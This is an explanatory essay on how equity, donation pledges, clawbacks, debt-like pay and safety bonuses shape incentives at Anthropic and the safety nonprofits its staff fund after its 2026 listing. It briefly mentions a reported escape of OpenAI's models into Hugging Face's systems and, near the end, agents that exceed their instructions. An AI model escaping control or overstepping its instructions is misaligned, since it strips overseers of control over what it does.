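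A donor-advised fund can end its dependence on Anthropic by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to and buying a broad mix of investments. That won't happen quickly, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Donors who expect the price to rise may also want to hold the stock longer.

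### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates that they hold about 1.69 billion shares in total. Her estimate of nearly $80 billion used the last private share price. At $83 a share, the pledge is worth about $112 billion.

The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and no one could sue them for changing their minds. Their lock-up is also the longest, at up to a year. They would lose little control by giving, since they can keep their say over the company with only 2% of their original shares.

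Each founder has about $20 billion of stock, so a 5% fall costs each of them $1 billion. If they keep their promise, $200 million of that is their own money and the other $800 million would have gone to charity. How much of this loss remains depends on what happens to the pledged shares:

| What a founder does with 80% of her stock | Her own loss in a 5% fall | Her charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
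| Keeps it for herself | $1 billion | $0 |
| Promises it but has not given it | $200 million | $800 million |
| Gives it to a charity that holds it | $200 million | $800 million |
| Gives it to a charity that has sold it and spread the money | $200 million | $0 |

Only the last arrangement removes most of the financial interest in Anthropic's share price. It would be hard to carry out quickly, because the seven founders' pledges cover 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in its public offering.

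For someone this rich, the charitable part may matter more than the personal part, because another $200 million can hardly change the life of a person who keeps $4 billion. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, donating $800 million would save 160,000 people, if the charities could use that much money well. A founder who believes this has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to grow.

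A donor who cared equally about everyone would also consider the people a dangerous model might hurt. If she judged the risks accurately, she would give up the $800 million to prevent a greater harm. But she might misjudge them. The good her donations could do is easy to picture, while the chance of a disaster is uncertain, and her generous purpose can make a conveniently low estimate of that chance feel responsible. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away most of his fortune and was later convicted of defrauding his customers.

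The founders may also give less than they promised, or give much later. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, as saying that the very rich often give modestly at first. He expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually. Until they do, a founder can change her mind and keep the money, so she still has the full $1 billion at stake.

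### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its own shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. The fund has about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers hurt by AI.

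According to the announcement, the company, its founders and its staff will dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good. The fund has 0.85 billion shares, the founders have pledged 1.35 billion, and the estimates above imply about 0.8 billion from staff and the match. These add up to about 3 billion shares, or nearly 18% of the share count on which the fund's 5% is based. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of the planned giving by about $3 billion.

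Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund when the share price reaches $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price, and again after each further 50% rise. Token Runner quotes a rule in the prospectus that the closing price must have been above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and that the average of the last ten days must also be above it. The stock's record high, on December 4, was 33 cents below the first threshold.

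At $124.50, another 2% would be worth about $45 billion. Directors who care about the fund's work would have a reason to keep the price above the threshold during those months, and bad safety news could cost the fund that money. This incentive would be weaker than a similar bonus for an executive, because the directors would not get rich from it. They could also add less, and they might be able to support the fund another way.

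Anthropic contrasts the fund with the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give executives. A founder who personally received 2% of the company at $124.50 would have a much stronger interest in reaching that price, so the fund is better in this respect. But it does not replace the founders' own stock, and the Amodeis also received restricted stock units (RSUs) in 2026.

The fund also has limited independence. It is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not a registered charity. Anthropic's board decides how the fund spends its money until the board approves another arrangement. The fund's shares have no vote, and the company says it will not use them for lobbying or political donations.

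*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) compares Anthropic's plans with the OpenAI Foundation's large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give than Anthropic's. In November 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees donate equity, as many had long asked to do.

### Safety groups that depend on Anthropic's stock

Some of this money will go to organisations that study or criticise AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to the company's president, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. The policy says outside reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic.

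A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic stock can still depend on its price. Suppose an evaluation group gets 60% of its $20 million budget from shares donated by Anthropic employees. If it publishes a damaging report and the share price falls 10%, the same number of donated shares brings in $1.2 million less. The group could lose far more if donors thought the report was unfair and stopped giving.

The group's staff may anticipate this without anyone threatening them, and drop an awkward research question before it reaches a donor, just as an employee can decide not to raise a concern. Donors can also influence which groups exist. A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that people in the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would mostly fund organisations that suit their interests.

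Transformer suggests that Anthropic employees' donations are likely to go mostly to groups that evaluate models or research alignment, and that PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, is unlikely to get much. Employees may simply believe that evaluation does more good than a pause. Most people who favour a pause do not work at Anthropic, so its staff would give less to groups like PauseAI even if their stock had no effect on their opinions.

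Some employees have given to causes that could restrict their own industry. According to Transformer, Anthropic's staff had donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians by March 2026. A group supporting AI safety regulation was also backing two of the four. Anthropic itself has given that group $40 million this year, so these donations did not put employees at odds with the company.

AI safety groups differ in what money they accept:

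- **METR**, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says that it usually applies tighter limits than this.
- **Epoch AI**, which tracks the progress of AI, does accept money from large AI companies.
- **The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI** had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier labs when Transformer asked in early 2026.

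METR's policy is the strongest, but it costs METR money. A smaller group may have no alternative, because AI safety already relies on very few large donors. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker financed mainly by the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of the field's funding. Anthropic's employees could fix this by choosing charities themselves, or make it worse by giving their money to Coefficient to distribute.

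The problem extends to groups that watch Anthropic's competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The next wave of such funding depends on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. A collapse in AI stocks could therefore leave the groups that examine AI companies short of money when those companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

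Critics already use these ties to dismiss warnings about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) questioned the independence of organisations with funding from Anthropic's allies. A group's findings may be accurate whoever pays for them, but readers who cannot check the findings often judge them by their funding.

Donors can reduce the conflict without giving less. A donor-advised fund that has sold its Anthropic shares can promise a nonprofit a fixed sum for five years, which would not change if the nonprofit published a critical report or the share price fell. Several donors could also pool their money and let someone outside the industry choose the recipients. Under either arrangement, nonprofits could still hope for another grant when the first one ends.

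### Refusing equity

An employee could avoid the conflict by taking no stock. Joe Carlsmith considered this when he joined Anthropic, but he accepted equity for the time being.

Anthropic's donation match makes refusing equity expensive for people who want to give. Under the older terms, someone who turned down 100,000 shares would, at the listing price, give up $4.15 million for herself and $16.6 million for charity. Her refusal would also slightly raise the value of everyone else's stock. For this to be worth it, she would have to believe that refusing would greatly improve her judgement or make outsiders trust her much more.

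Sam Altman, the best-known executive without a direct stake in his company, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company has acknowledged that he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. The board later discussed giving him equity, but he received none when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Altman's case shows that refusing equity may change little. OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars, released products quickly and dropped its profit cap under a chief executive with almost nothing to gain from its share price. He had other reasons to want the company to succeed, including power, reputation and his investments in companies that deal with OpenAI. For example, he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders when it agreed in 2024 to license its content to OpenAI. And nearly everyone around him owned equity, so his staff still wanted the company's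 value to rise.

A rule against owning stock is easier to apply to the people who supervise a company. Anthropic describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested trustees". They can elect most of the board but own no shares. But outsiders know less about the company than the people they oversee, and may have less time for it.

Anthropic's trustees hold no stock, but a trustee's charity could still benefit from a high share price through donations. The trustee Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, and many of Anthropic's donors favour global health. A stricter rule would also cover gifts of Anthropic stock, or of money from selling it, to organisations that trustees lead.

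Paying evaluators in cash would give a lab some of the same independence among people who know its models well. It would be affordable, since replacing $1 million of stock a year with cash for each of 100 evaluators would cost $100 million a year, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It would be harder to persuade evaluators to accept cash while their colleagues keep stock that might triple in value.

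### Deferred pay and clawbacks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries concluded that bankers had earned bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. They made banks delay part of each bonus for years so that problems had time to appear.

British rules on bankers' bonuses are among the strictest. Large banks must defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take important risks, or 60% if the bonus is very large. Banks can cancel deferred pay they have not yet handed over (malus). They can also demand the return of money already paid (clawback) for at least seven years after the award, which can extend to ten years for senior managers if an investigation is under way. In October 2025, regulators roughly halved the longest deferral period, to four years, partly to make London more attractive to banks.

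Suppose a banker earns a £1 million bonus with 60% deferred in equal parts over four years. She gets £400,000 at once and £150,000 in each of the next two years. If the bank then discovers that she ignored its risk limits, it can cancel the remaining £300,000 and try to recover the £700,000 it has paid her. Recovering money is much harder than cancelling it, because she may have spent it or may fight the claim in court.

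Vesting already delays much of an AI researcher's pay, so deferral alone would add little. A longer wait for stock would also tie her pay to the share price for longer. The useful part of the banking rules is the power to reduce an award because of how someone handled risk.

Boards sometimes use such powers. Wells Fargo's board did so only after the public learned that employees had opened accounts customers had not asked for. It took back or cancelled about $69 million of pay awarded to its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million awarded to the former head of its retail bank.

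Anthropic's listing brought its executives under a much narrower American rule. A listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover any extra pay its executives received in the previous three years because of the errors, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not stock that vests only with time. The RSUs that the Amodeis received in 2026 therefore probably fall outside it, and a dangerous model release would not trigger it.

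*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, models how a bank responds when regulators require it to delay pay. In the model, moderate deferral reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good offers elsewhere. If the required delay is too long, managers become less careful because the bank changes the rest of their contract. Leading AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so they resemble the managers for whom moderate deferral works, but they could also move to a lab with no such rules.

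People may also respond to a clawback by shifting to behaviour it does not cover. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), Chan, Chen and colleagues studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Managers made fewer of the questionable accounting adjustments that could trigger a clawback, and instead changed real spending, such as research budgets, to reach their profit targets. At an AI lab, a penalty for failing a required test could lead managers to require fewer tests.

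An AI company could also misuse its power to cancel equity. OpenAI's old exit agreement let it take back units from people who criticised it. A safer rule would apply only to senior decision makers and list the conduct that triggers it, such as knowingly hiding a failed test. It would leave the decision to people outside management and state that speaking publicly about risk can never be a reason to cancel equity.

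### Pay that behaves like debt

A lender to a company gets a fixed amount if the company survives and may lose most of it if the company fails, so she has no reason to want a gamble that could double the share price. Jensen and Meckling pointed out in 1976 that a manager who held both debt and equity would have less reason to gamble with lenders' money. Economists use the term "inside debt" for a manager's fixed claims on her own company, such as unsecured pensions and deferred cash.

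In the earlier example, skipping a safety test raises a company's value by 2% but creates a 1% chance of destroying it. An executive with $10 million of stock gains about $98,000 on average by skipping the test. If the company also owes her $10 million in cash ten years from now, the 1% chance of losing that sum costs her $100,000 on average, slightly more than she gains on her stock.

Banking provides some evidence. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were closely matched to shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and possibly did worse. Those executives lost large sums on their own stock, which suggests that they had not seen the danger. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that banks were less likely to get into trouble if their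 chief executives held more inside debt relative to equity in 2006. Cautious banks may have been more likely to pay this way, so the debt itself may not have made them safer.

Debt-like pay protects the company, and it benefits the public only where the public's interests overlap with the company's. The executive in the example now has a reason to run the test, but her reason is the same whether an accident would harm only the company or cause $10 trillion of damage to others. In a catastrophe large enough to end the financial system, both her stock and her deferred cash would be worthless.

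In 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested a version that would give more weight to harm to others. Banks would put part of senior employees' pay into a pool of deferred debt, and the pool would help pay any large fine. Each person would lose money if a colleague broke the law, so everyone would have a reason to watch for misconduct and report it early.

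An AI company could set up such a pool for its executives and pay fines and damages for safety failures from it first. The pool would matter only if regulators and courts imposed penalties, and many dangerous decisions about AI are still legal. The pool would also give the whole management team a reason to hide a failure from the authorities, so the company would need to protect the pay of anyone who reported one.

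### Bonuses for safety and security

Some companies pay executives directly for safety. Microsoft did this after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into US officials' email in 2023. For the financial year that began in July 2024, it based a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity.

The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the previous year to reflect the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, because he received $71 million of stock. A safety bonus has little influence if it is small compared with an executive's equity. For an Anthropic founder with $20 billion of stock, a $5 million bonus is worth as much as a 0.025% change in the share price.

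In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the largest US companies. About half linked the chief executive's pay to environmental or social goals, but most of those that disclosed the share tied only 1.5% to 3% of pay to these goals. Outsiders usually could not tell whether executives had earned that part of their pay.

The larger a safety bonus is, the more it matters how safety is measured. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year and called 2010 its best year for safety by its statistical measures. The bonus formula was based on how often people were hurt and how serious incidents could have been, so a year with few routine injuries scored well despite the disaster.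 After public criticism, senior executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

An AI lab could repeat this mistake by paying staff for a low number of reported incidents, which would give them a reason to report fewer. Paying them for the number of problems they find would encourage them to file trivial ones. A bonus for finishing every planned test on time would reward effort, but it could also encourage quick tests that were unlikely to find anything.

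Paying evaluators for accurate forecasts would avoid some of these problems. Before a release, an evaluator could state the probability *p* that someone will find a specified serious flaw within a year. The lab would later pay her $100,000 × (1 − (*p* − *o*)²), where *o* is 1 if someone finds the flaw and 0 otherwise. Suppose she believes the chance is 20%. If she reports 20%, she can expect $84,000. If she reports 5% to help the release go ahead, she can expect $81,750.

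Honesty is therefore worth $2,250 to her. An evaluator with $40 million of stock would expect to lose slightly less, $2,000, by raising an objection that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lowering the share price by 5%. But the forecasts work only if someone independent looks for the flaw afterward, because an evaluator who predicts that there is no flaw gains whenever nobody finds one.

The lab also needs many forecasts to tell a careful evaluator from a lucky one, so the method suits common failures such as leaked data or agents that exceed their instructions. The lab cannot use it to fairly reward anyone for judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. For that work, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports a fixed salary, because any bonus would draw the evaluator's attention toward the dangers that are easiest to count.
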